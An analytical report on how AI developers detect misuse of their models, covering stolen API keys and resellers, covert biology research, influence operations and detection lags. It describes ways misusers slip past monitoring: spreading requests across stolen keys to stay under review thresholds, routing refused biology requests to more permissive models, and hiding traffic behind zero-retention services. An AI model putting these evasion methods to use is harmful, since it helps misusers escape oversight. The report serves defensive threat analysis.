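An organisation that has been hacked sees the damage, and may see it long before the developer or the key's owner notices anything. But it usually can't tell which model the attacker used, let alone whose key. The people shown in Storm-2139's images had a slightly better chance of learning where the images came from, because Microsoft attaches a record of origin to pictures made with its AI. That record helped investigators trace many of the images back to Microsoft's service.

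So each of them holds evidence the others need. Even if the retail chain had discovered its break-in on the first day, it would have had no reason to call the company whose stolen key the attacker was using to pay for it.

### Records under the wrong name

A developer may store every request an attacker sends without realising that they all came from one person. Microsoft said in its complaint that Azure stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, keeps each customer's data separate, and lets reviewers open only what the monitoring system has flagged. These protections are sensible for businesses that send confidential material to a model, but they make it harder to spot one thief using many customers' keys.

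Suppose a thief's requests set off 60 warnings in a week, and reviewers examine any customer with ten or more. If the thief used a single account, the reviewers would examine it. But if the thief spread the requests evenly over keys stolen from 20 customers, each customer would have only three warnings and the reviewers would examine none of them, even though the developer would have the same evidence.

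Azure also lets approved customers with sensitive data turn off abuse monitoring, in which case it stores none of their prompts. If a thief stole such a customer's key, Microsoft could learn that somebody had used the model but not for what purpose. For other customers, a 30-day storage limit would mean that the first requests of a month-long campaign were being deleted as it ended.

The usual penalties also fall on the owner of a stolen key instead of the thief. When Azure confirms abuse, it emails the customer and normally offers a chance to explain or fix the problem. It may suspend a customer who does neither, or whose case is severe. The email helps the key's owner because it may be the first sign of the theft, but a suspension could shut down the owner's business while the thief moves to another key.

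Replacing the key is a better remedy. But as with the distillers' banned accounts, a way past the model's refusals will usually work just as well with another customer's key.

Anthropic connected the requests in its 2026 cases, since it couldn't otherwise have counted the hacktivist's targets, but it doesn't explain how. The requests probably had features in common whichever key they used, such as the same tools, target list and network addresses. GTG-50020's automatic switch may have been especially revealing, since an attack that stops under one name and resumes under another within moments is hard to explain innocently. But a developer can see this only if both keys are for its own models.

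Anthropic also published network addresses for all three attackers, the kind of detail that critics had found missing from its report on GTG-1002.

### The market in stolen access

Many thieves sell the keys they steal to brokers instead of using them. The brokers supply resellers, who offer cheap access to well-known models. A reseller runs its customers' requests through one stolen key until the key stops working or reaches its spending limit, then switches to another. In a hypothetical case, a reseller who pays $500 for a key good for $5,000 of use, and sells that use at half price, makes a profit of $2,000.

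The customers of a reseller of stolen keys include hackers who want to hide their identity and people who just want a discount. Their requests reach the developer mixed together under the name of the key's owner. An investigator who finds a dangerous request must first work out that the owner didn't send it, and then which customer did. The reseller may be the only one who knows, and it has good reasons not to help.

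Some sellers cheat their customers too. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude. The group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their Anthropic login details for sale to other resellers. In a similar scheme that Anthropic describes, the malicious program stayed on the victim's computer and sent the thieves each new login as it appeared, so changing a stolen key didn't help while the program was running.

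This fraud could mislead investigators in two ways. First, Anthropic would have no record of requests from a malicious customer who wrongly believed he was using Claude. Those requests would have gone to whoever ran the other model, probably under an account that GTG-50021 controlled. Second, if the customer had his own Claude account, its records might include requests from a stranger who had bought his login.

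## Biological research carried out through covert access

Scientists also reach Claude through resellers and fake accounts. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes five cases in which biologists used the model for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic calls them working scientists and does not assert that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger. The cases are evidence that people concealed their use of dual-use knowledge, which can heal or harm, but they don't prove malice.

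Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, so a scientist there has to hide his location to use it, even for work nobody would object to. This explains part of the concealment, but some of the five cases also involved hiding what the research was for. Volz's New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, as saying of the most suspicious case, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised".

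### One blocked request

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus, which would mean altering its genes to give it a new or stronger property. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which causes fever and severe pain that can last for weeks or months, and no licensed drug treats it. The work concerned how the virus spreads and escapes the immune system. Research like this can lead to better vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, yet they planned to work at a military research institute.

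As far as Anthropic could tell, the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application, but the company investigated further because of the combination of the subject and the military institute. It found that such a request would normally have come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, at civilian and military institutions in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent its traffic through American servers to disguise its origin and used a service with zero data retention so that nobody stored what the scientists asked. If Claude was going to refuse a request, the platform could send it to another company's model.

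Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised the traffic, and told governments and the other affected AI labs. The platform's operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform again through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Meanwhile, the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

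### What Anthropic would have known without it

Under zero data retention, Anthropic still runs its classifiers on the traffic, keeps their results, and can keep content that they flag. It stores no content from requests that the classifiers let through. Without the blocked application, Anthropic would have known roughly how much the zero-retention service was using Claude, but very little about who was using it or why.

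Anthropic would also have had some records of the platform's developers, who used Claude for their own programming through resellers and fake accounts outside the zero-retention service. These conversations look harmless to anyone who doesn't know about the virologists. For example, Claude wrote much of the code for sending biology requests to other models because the developers presented it as a way to deal with unnecessary refusals, which plenty of honest companies want to do. Anthropic might have banned these accounts for reselling without ever connecting them with gain-of-function research. The competitor whose model received the refused requests would have had the most worrying records, probably without knowing why it was receiving those requests.

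The investigation began with this application, but Anthropic doesn't explain why it arrived in a form that its staff could examine. The company says the request would "normally" have gone through the platform, which suggests that somebody sent it another way, perhaps by mistake.

After the bans, the platform's developers changed the service to send biology requests straight to more permissive models, and they added a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Suppose the platform's customers write 20 requests a month that Claude's classifier would block. If the platform diverts 95% of them, Anthropic gets one warning a month instead of 20. Anthropic doesn't learn about the other 19 requests, although Claude still gives no help with them.

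After the operator returned, Claude helped edit documents from the chikungunya research, and Anthropic inferred from them that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. A developer that only counted banned accounts would have missed this.

### Weeks on a weak model and an hour on a strong one

Also in May, Anthropic discovered a scientist outside the United States who had planned research on highly pathogenic bird flu over several weeks and thousands of messages. The research concerned how the virus adapts to mammals and how it causes severe disease outside the lungs and airways. People have almost no immunity to these viruses, which have killed about half of those with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. Knowing which changes to the virus matter could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help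 somebody make a dangerous strain. A laboratory accident could also do great harm.

The scientist worked in a credible institutional setting, but reached Claude through a rented American server and an anonymous email address. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of research, so the scientist used Claude Sonnet 4 and then, when Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. These are among the company's weakest models and can't do expert-level biology. Anthropic estimates that they mainly saved the scientist clerical work in analysing data and designing studies.

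Pushing the scientist onto weaker models limited the help they could get, but it probably also delayed detection. Anthropic had given its older models lighter safeguards because they could do less damage, so the planning continued for weeks. A stronger model's safeguards would have blocked it on the first day and perhaps flagged it. Anthropic doesn't say what eventually drew its attention.

A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the design of the experiments and the statistical plan. The customer was one of more than a dozen unrelated people sharing a single Claude account, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with the model in a few days. The application was for a state-associated laboratory that works with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, and it proposed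 to study how these viruses suppress the immune system. The classifier let the work through because the stated aim was benign enough, though the same knowledge could help somebody who wanted a more harmful virus.

An investigation that starts from stored records is unlikely to interrupt work that takes only an hour. The application would also have been hard to spot among the account's other traffic. If drafting it took 50 messages out of 20,000, it made up 0.25% of what the account sent. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to servers also used by a group of accounts it had already banned, so the reseller's habits may have been easier to recognise than the customer's research.

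When a user asks the stronger Fable 5 about restricted biology, the system passes the question to Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes as less able to help a malicious user. That may well be right, but the poxvirus application suggests that Opus 5 can still do a good deal of a specialist's desk work. Carrying out the experiments is much harder than writing the application and requires trained staff, live virus and high-containment facilities, all of which this customer's laboratory said it had.

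### Two toxin projects that the classifier let through

Two other researchers worked on toxins, which can poison people but can't spread between them. One used Claude to build an atlas of molecules from animal venoms, and then a program that generated improved versions of them. The stated goal was to develop new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. The atlas also covered molecules that paralyse, and some of the underlying toxins are under export controls because they could serve as incapacitating weapons. The researcher cited articles about the dual-use nature of such work, and so evidently knew about the problem.

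The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national programme, again mostly with medical aims. The work also covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a virus on the World Health Organization's list of priority epidemic threats. The researcher used Claude to write quarterly progress reports and told it to keep the descriptions of the bacterial toxin and the viral proteins vague.

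The vagueness may have had an ordinary purpose, such as protecting unpublished results or following a state programme's secrecy rules, though it looks bad. It hid the agents only from the reports' readers, since the researcher had discussed them with Claude. Anthropic uses this case as its example of how scientists inadvertently reveal to an AI company secrets that governments would struggle to obtain.

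The classifier hardly interfered with either project, as Anthropic had intended. Anthropic designed it to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these researchers were experts looking for new molecules. A stricter classifier would obstruct valuable medical research. For example, scientists developed captopril, a common blood pressure medicine, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A model that refused to discuss venom would be of little use to researchers looking for similar drugs.

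Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions. It doesn't cite a rule about biological research that either researcher broke, so a scientist who did the same work in a supported country might still have an account.

### Whether skilled users look legitimate

Anthropic argues that openly malicious actors are often unsophisticated. Someone who knows that developers look for misuse will present dangerous work as ordinary research, which is easy in biology because so much ordinary research is dual-use. The scientists involved may themselves believe the work is legitimate. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, a senior official there who defected in 1992, described people who learned the true purpose only after being promoted.

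If Anthropic is right, a safeguard that screens for stated bad intent will mostly catch the people least able to carry it out. It would have missed all five cases, because nobody in them stated a plan to hurt anyone. The classifier that blocked the chikungunya application screened for the subject of the request, which is harder to change, even for a skilled user with a good cover story.

But an unskilled user can still be dangerous if the model supplies the skill. Anthropic makes this point in the same report's account of hacking, where it concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. A model helps less in biology, since it can't grow a virus for someone who has no laboratory. Still, the people who openly ask for a weapon may gain the most from a capable model, and checking for them takes little effort.

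The argument is also no reason to suspect a scientist merely because he looks respectable. Suppose 100,000 biologists use a model honestly, ten skilled people use it to develop weapons, and all of them look legitimate. About one user in 10,000 is then dangerous. If a tenth of the honest users and all ten dangerous users hide their location, about one in 1,000 of the users with hidden locations is dangerous. If 1% of the honest users in that group and half of the dangerous ones work at military institutes, an investigator who examines only those military users will find 100 honest scientists and five dangerous ones.

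In this invented example, the investigator misses half of the dangerous users, and about 95% of the people examined are innocent. This illustrates why Anthropic looks at institutions and methods of access as well as requests, and why it can have good reasons to investigate someone and still be unable to say that they meant harm.

Two outside experts who read the report before its release were more alarmed than Anthropic. Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence at the Pentagon under President Obama, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported fears that bad actors were covertly using AI to build pathogens. Both know a lot about state weapons programmes in general, but Anthropic had access to the conversations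 and declined to go that far, so Weber's description is best read as a suspicion.

### Thirty-five research efforts in thirty days

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. One would expect this if scientists in blocked countries want Claude for the same reasons as scientists elsewhere.

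Anthropic's count of 35 research efforts is probably too low. To count an effort, Anthropic needed some record of it and a reason to connect it with an institution, and a scientist using a zero-retention service through an intermediary may have provided neither. The research it missed may not be as innocent as the research it found.

Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that researchers linked to worrying states routinely get around its controls, often knowing that their work is dual-use. It doesn't take them as evidence that Claude is about to help somebody carry out a biological attack. It concludes that filtering requests isn't enough, and that developers also need to verify who their users are and keep records of their activity for some time.

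### Verified access and its critics

The present safeguards hinder biologists' everyday work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Patients, students and doctors benefited most. Fable 5 still didn't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers couldn't use it for their work.

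More precise filtering may not solve this. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested whether a filter could stop risky biology requests without hindering legitimate users. Its estimates of interference with harmless requests had upper limits of 51.8% and 40.9%, so the study could not confirm that selective filtering worked.

Verified access would let a developer relax the filter for people it has checked. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals more permissive versions of its models. In late August, Anthropic said it was working with the US government on access to its most capable class of models and had enrolled the first participants. OpenAI's comparable scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for select institutions that have service agreements with it. OpenAI admits that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers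 with beneficial aims. Weber goes further and would give only trusted researchers access to models that can do this level of biology.

Some biologists object to the whole approach. *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (June 2026), an anonymous biologist's guest essay on Cremieux Recueil's blog, argues that all technology is dual-use, so Anthropic has to show that biology has an unusual imbalance between harm and benefit before restricting legitimate research. The essay also warns that calls for regulation can produce blunt rules. Anthropic's chief executive had called for government regulation of AI, and the US government responded with export controls on Fable 5.

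The five cases, published three months later, don't really meet this demand. They show that scientists wanted Claude's help with risky subjects, but not that the help made anyone more dangerous. In the cases involving the two riskiest viruses, the classifier blocked the original chikungunya request, and the influenza researcher got mostly clerical help. Anthropic's better argument is that a pandemic could kill so many people that a developer can't wait for proof. This justifies caution about a few kinds of work much more easily than it justifies blocking nearly all biology. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, favouring access tied to verified users and purposes, with logs and audits, over restrictions on whole fields of science.

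Verification also has a practical weakness. *BioTIER* (2026) recommends giving verified scientists access to some restricted biology under institutional oversight, but notes that users may share or fake credentials, and that confirming someone's identity doesn't reveal his intentions. Several of the scientists in Anthropic's cases seem to have had real posts at real institutions, and a check of their credentials alone might have admitted them. They were ruled out because of their country. A Biopreparat researcher could also have passed an interview about his motives, because he believed his work was defensive.

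Verified access would still give a developer a name and an institution to contact when something looks wrong, which is more than a reseller provides. It would do little about people the programme turns away. An honest virologist in an unsupported country would still have the same reason to use a covert platform, and the chikungunya platform already sent its customers to whichever model would answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists models with published weights and inconsistent customer checks as the main gaps in such controls, and finds no binding system for verifying who gets access to models.

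### Privacy and the missing record

Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention with Fable 5. It argued that skilled misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts, so a program that checks each request separately and then discards it will miss the pattern. The chikungunya platform is a good example, since most of its individual requests may have been unremarkable.

Many companies had chosen zero data retention for reasons unrelated to misuse. Banks, hospitals and law firms hold other people's confidential information, and some told Anthropic that storing it with another company would break privacy rules. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that Anthropic's data retention requirement overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated. Forrester also objected that Anthropic was deciding what risk is acceptable for companies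 around the world without any real public governance. Microsoft was among the companies that restricted their staff's use of the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

Anthropic agreed to a compromise in less than three months. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets a company keep the records in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons, and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff can review them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention.

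Warning the customer should work well when the customer is a bank whose key has been stolen, but less well when it is an intermediary that sells access to others. A warning about the chikungunya research might have gone to the zero-retention service that was passing on the platform's requests. Anthropic would then have depended on that service to investigate the platform, its own paying customer.

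The retention rule also didn't apply to older models, which Anthropic lets customers with zero-retention agreements continue to use on the existing terms. The influenza researcher spent weeks using two of these models. They probably gave little practical help, but the researcher's messages revealed a research programme on a potential pandemic virus, and a developer that doesn't store such messages can't warn anyone about it.

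## Influence operations and the tips that exposed them

The scientists in those five cases wrote grant applications and progress reports that few outsiders would ever see. People who run covert influence operations hide their identity, but they have to publish their articles and posts to sway public opinion. A journalist, a social media company or another AI developer may therefore notice an operation and tell the developer whose model it uses.

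### How nine investigations began

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations and gives some information on how the company found each. It rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six (the widest public exposure).

| Case | Operation | Reach | Stated source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-04001 | Russian propaganda on Central African radio | 4 | Tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner |
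| GTG-54004 | Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | 1 | Tip from OpenAI |
| GTG-84005 | Commercial election manipulation in Malaysia | 2 | Internal detection |
| GTG-24015 | News production for Russian state media | Not rated | Internal detection |
| GTG-54002 | About 70 false news sites | 2 | Investigation |
| GTG-34001 | Three Iranian state propaganda institutions | 3 | Investigation |
| GTG-54006 | Automated fake news in Bangladesh | 3 | Investigation |
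| GTG-84006 | Impersonation by an exiled Iranian opposition movement | 2 | Investigation |
| GTG-84002 | Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | 3 | Investigation |

Two cases began with outside tips, and Anthropic credits the other seven to its own detection or investigation. But crediting a case to an investigation leaves open what prompted it. Anthropic's internal investigation in the Kenyan case, for example, began with a tip from OpenAI. Any of the five cases credited only to investigations could also have begun with an outside tip, so the total is between two and seven.

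Even an exact count would still be weak evidence about influence operations in general. Anthropic picked notable cases, not a random sample, and it may also have left out sources who didn't want credit. If the nine were a random sample, two tips would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 60%.

An operation's reach may affect who finds it. Outside researchers reported the radio operation, the only one that Anthropic rated as high as four. The Kenyan posts reached no real audience, and the tip about them came from another AI developer, which can notice an operation before it becomes popular. This pattern is plausible, but two cases are far too few to establish it.

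### A radio station and two invoices

A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017, according to All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the group's networks. The user supplied talking points that favoured Russia and attacked France, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that seemed to come from Central African journalists.

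Claude also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommended which employees to fire. The operator wanted it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, but Claude refused. The operator attributed the material to anonymous sources instead.

Much of this would have been hard to distinguish from a journalist's ordinary work, since Anthropic says most of the content looked as if a regular local reporter had written it. Anthropic began its review after the tip from All Eyes on Wagner and INPACT, the organisation behind that project. Their reporting also confirmed the identities of the people involved.

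INPACT's evidence included two invoices for the models, described in All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026). The invoices carried a Western name and the address of an apartment in Madrid. INPACT traced them to a leading figure in the Central African branch of Politology, an influence organisation that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, now controls. Anthropic believes the operator in its case was Politology's local media coordinator, who was probably the same person, though Anthropic doesn't name anyone.

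An invoice can show who paid for a model but not what they asked it to do. Anthropic had the conversations and could find that out once it knew whose to check. Anthropic doesn't say when the tip arrived or how long the operator had been using Claude by then, so we don't know how long the use went undetected.

### Warnings between AI companies

In the Kenyan case, one operator used Claude to write or polish political posts in batches of 50 and told it to make them look spontaneous. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator used the same template to advertise shops, with a link in every fifth post. A classifier that checks one request at a time would therefore have trouble telling the political campaign from marketing.

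OpenAI told Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's platform, which presumably means that banned users were returning. Anthropic then investigated suspected coordinated posting in Kenya and found the operator's Claude account. A banned user can usually start again on a competitor's model with a clean record, unless the developer that banned him warns the competitor.

Developers also learn from each other's published reports. In October 2025, OpenAI said that Anthropic's account of an influence operation earlier that year had enabled it to identify the actor as the one behind "A2Z", an operation that OpenAI had disrupted and named in 2024. The actor may have moved to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT, or may have used both models from the start. Each company had investigated part of the actor's work, and OpenAI could connect the parts only because Anthropic had published enough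 detail.

OpenAI has also had banned operators return to its own models. Its June 2025 threat report describes one such group, STORM-2035, under the heading "Recidivist Influence Activity". A developer that kept records from the earlier ban has an advantage when a group returns because it already knows how the group works. A private warning gives another developer some of that advantage and can arrive months before a public report.

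### Seventy newsrooms and an ambiguous date

Anthropic traced GTG-54002's roughly 70 false news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The agency published the articles under invented reporters' names. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles and spread them.

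Anthropic says it disrupted the operation early, before the network built a real audience, but the network had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

An outsider could have spotted some of the signs. On 11 September 2025 the supposedly independent sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The sites also shared hosting, which helped Anthropic connect them to a single operator's account.

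The report covers disruptions from December 2025 to August 2026, so the ban came 81 to 354 days after those articles. Anthropic writes that it "detected signs of coordinated inauthentic behavior on September 11, 2025", which could mean that its staff noticed the articles that day. If so, they took that whole time to finish investigating and ban the account.

The sentence could also mean that investigators found the articles later and used their publication date. In that case, Anthropic may have acted within days of noticing the network, after missing it for months. This reading seems somewhat more likely, because matching publication times are the kind of detail investigators find when they reconstruct a network's history. Either way, the misuse probably began before September, because the agency registered the sites' addresses in mid-2025 and most of the fake accounts date from June and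 July.

### Reports to a superior in Russia

OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 describes a Russian operation, Dark Clark, that ran a supposed research organisation, the Social Research Center. The centre published work on relations between India and Latin America. The operators used the false name Mia Clark to hire local researchers, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, says OpenAI identified more than 60 of the centre's articles, many of them original research.

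The operators mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. In Peru they posed as education officials and told schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Russia uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press.

According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but they used it mostly to write reports to an unknown superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign material with its models. OpenAI learned about much of the operation from the operators' reports to their superior.

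Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that these reports shed light on campaigns not previously linked to Russia. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI compared their claims with what had appeared in public. It confirmed that the stories about the Peruvian schools existed. OpenAI rated the operation five on the Breakout Scale, higher than any other it had disrupted.

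The boasting also makes it harder to tell who the operators were. They claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They might have been part of Politology or just taking credit for its work. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner, which could suggest a connection, but a competitor might do that too. OpenAI couldn't determine whether the same organisation was responsible.

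The other operation in OpenAI's report, Bogus Bylines, came from Iran. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and pitch them to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 such articles in about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI thought a company might be doing this for a paying client but could not identify the company.

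Neither Antoniuk nor Bot Mutiny reports what first led OpenAI to the two operations. INPACT's invoices could have led it to the Russian one, since INPACT published them three months earlier and one of the products was ChatGPT, but Lautman points out that INPACT's investigation didn't establish a connection between those accounts and Dark Clark.

Whatever the lead was, OpenAI learned much of what it knew about Dark Clark because the operators wrote their reports with ChatGPT. If they had written the reports themselves, the fake emails and planted stories could have been just as effective, but OpenAI would have known much less about them.

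### What each investigator can see

Developers see how an operation makes its content, including instructions and plans that never appear in the published result. In June 2026 OpenAI described Chinese operators who generated images and comments attacking American tariffs. The operators told ChatGPT to leave out Xi Jinping and include only Donald Trump, an instruction that someone who saw only a finished image could not have known about.

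Developers can also discover campaigns before they happen. UNITED24 Media's *OpenAI Disrupts Russia-Linked ChatGPT Misuse* reports that when OpenAI banned accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar, it found rough plans for campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

Some operators identify themselves while talking to the model. The people in GTG-34001 used foreign phone numbers and private networks to hide that they were in Iran, but repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. They had to explain their work to get useful documents from Claude.

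Developers usually can't see what happens to an operator's content after it is published. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic counted at least 300 invented stories but couldn't identify all the channels that carried them. Its report is also inconsistent about testimony that the operator in GTG-84002 wrote for other people to deliver at the United Nations. The summary of trends says someone delivered such testimony at a live session, but the account of the case says Anthropic can't confirm that the testimony reached its audience. Someone who attended the session could probably settle the matter by comparing the speeches with the drafts.

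Social media companies can see how an influence operation distributes its content. They know when accounts were created, where people log in from and whether anyone responds. One of the fake journalists in the Iranian operation claimed to be an American freelance writer, but Instagram's public account information placed the account in Iran, and X's showed that it connected through an app for West Asia (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes the screenshots).

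Operators work hard to mislead these companies. The platform in the Malaysian case managed about 1,000 fake accounts, made them behave normally for a while before using them, and regularly changed their network addresses. X might have mistaken many of them for real people. Anthropic could tell they were fake without seeing any of their posts, because the operator had used Claude to build the control panel, which included a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive.

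Journalists and researchers can identify the people behind an influence operation and trace its funding. An anonymous source sent 76 internal documents from the Politology network to the editor of The Continent, an African newspaper. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine* describes 1,431 pages, including staff biographies and accounting records, and puts spending on disinformation at €7.3 million. *Russian agents* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado) uses these documents to identify two front companies that financed the network and two intelligence officers who oversaw it. A former participant also told journalists about cash payments and intermediaries in the Central African media (Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil*). An AI developer is unlikely to learn about such payments unless an operator mentions them to the model.

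Outsiders can sometimes expose part of an influence operation by asking the people it names. The website of copied academic work that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 belonged to a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked were copies, and that its models had written none of the site's articles. The institute also listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, none of whom had heard of it (Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*). The experts could have exposed that part of the deception without knowing anything about ChatGPT, but they had no reason to look for their names on the site.

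A tip is most useful when it includes something the developer can search for. A billing name could lead Anthropic to one account among millions, whereas a general warning about Russian propaganda in Africa would leave Anthropic to do most of the searching itself. If developers recorded how every case began, researchers could use the overlap between what developers and outsiders found to estimate how many operations both had missed.

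## How long misuse runs before it is detected

The misuse duration is the time from the first misuse to the ban of the accounts involved, and the detection lag is the time from the first misuse to when the developer recognises it. The lag is the better measure of how well a user hid, because the duration also includes any time the developer spends tracing the operation before ending it. Anthropic, for example, spent ten days finding and banning GTG-1002's accounts. Developers rarely publish enough dates to calculate the lag, so outsiders have to use the duration, and often they know only part of it.

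The table lists the cases with usable dates. Most come from two Anthropic reports, the September 2026 report and the earlier *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). A full duration has a known start and end. A lower bound means that the misuse lasted at least that long, and an upper bound means that it lasted no longer. A window is the period over which somebody counted something, such as victims or messages, so the misuse may have begun long before it or continued long after.

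| Case | What the figure covers | Length | Type of figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korean malware group | Four accounts created on 22 October 2024 | No misuse | Full duration |
| GTG-50029, hacktivist on stolen keys | Campaign in spring 2026 | About a month | Full duration, rounded |
| Bird flu researcher | Conversations with weaker Claude models | Several weeks | Full duration, rounded |
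| Campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure | Whole campaign | Nine months | Full duration, as stated |
| GTG-27005, drone software | Mid-May to the end of August 2026 | At most 15 weeks | Upper bound |
| GTG-1002, espionage | First confirmed attack to last ban | At most 24 days | Upper bound, without preparation |
| Mexican government breach | Attacks from late December 2025 | About seven weeks | Lower bound |
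| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Use of one stolen key | About three weeks | Lower bound |
| Distillation of OpenAI's models | 1 to 28 July 2026 | 27 days | Lower bound |
| Alibaba's distillation of Claude | 22 April 2026 into July | Ten weeks | Lower bound |
| GTG-54002, false news sites | 11 September 2025 to the ban | 81 days | Lower bound |
| GTG-24015, Russian state media | Moldovan election campaign to the ban | 64 days | Lower bound |
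| GTG-2002, extortion | Count of victims | A month | Window |
| GTG-10007, search for software flaws | Count of possible flaws | A month | Window |
| GTG-50020, attacks on AI companies | One series of attacks | About four days | Window |
| GTG-15001, dating apps | Count of fake profiles | Two weeks | Window |
| Distillation of Claude by four other laboratories | Counts of exchanges | 14 days to three months | Window |
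| GTG-5004, ransomware seller | First known advertisement to Anthropic's report | Seven months | Window |
| Bogus Bylines, Iranian articles | Publication dates | 14 months | Window |

Only four of the 19 rows give even a roughly complete duration, and these range from zero to nine months, so an average would be nearly meaningless.

### The cases from August 2025

GTG-2002 was a criminal who used Claude Code to break into networks, steal data and threaten to publish it. Claude analysed the victims' finances to set ransoms, which ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, and wrote ransom notes that appeared when their computers started. Anthropic says the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations "in just the last month", or about one every two days, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. We can't tell from this when the criminal started. It is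 also unclear which month Anthropic meant, because it published the report in August but later wrote, in its report on GTG-1002, that it had identified GTG-2002 in June.

A Chinese hacker used Claude "over a 9-month campaign" against targets in Vietnam, the longest duration of misuse that Anthropic has stated. The hacker appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. An investigator found the campaign through what Anthropic calls ad hoc threat hunting, which means searching records for suspicious activity rather than responding to an alarm. So either no alarm went off during those nine months or nobody acted on one. Anthropic mentions extra monitoring and warnings to the authorities but no ban, so the misuse may have lasted longer than nine months.

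One case doesn't establish that Anthropic's chance of catching such a hacker on a given day was tiny. If a developer has a 1% chance each day of stopping each operation, as with the invented fraudster, about one operation in 15 will still last nine months. A developer that faces a few dozen hackers should expect a couple that last this long.

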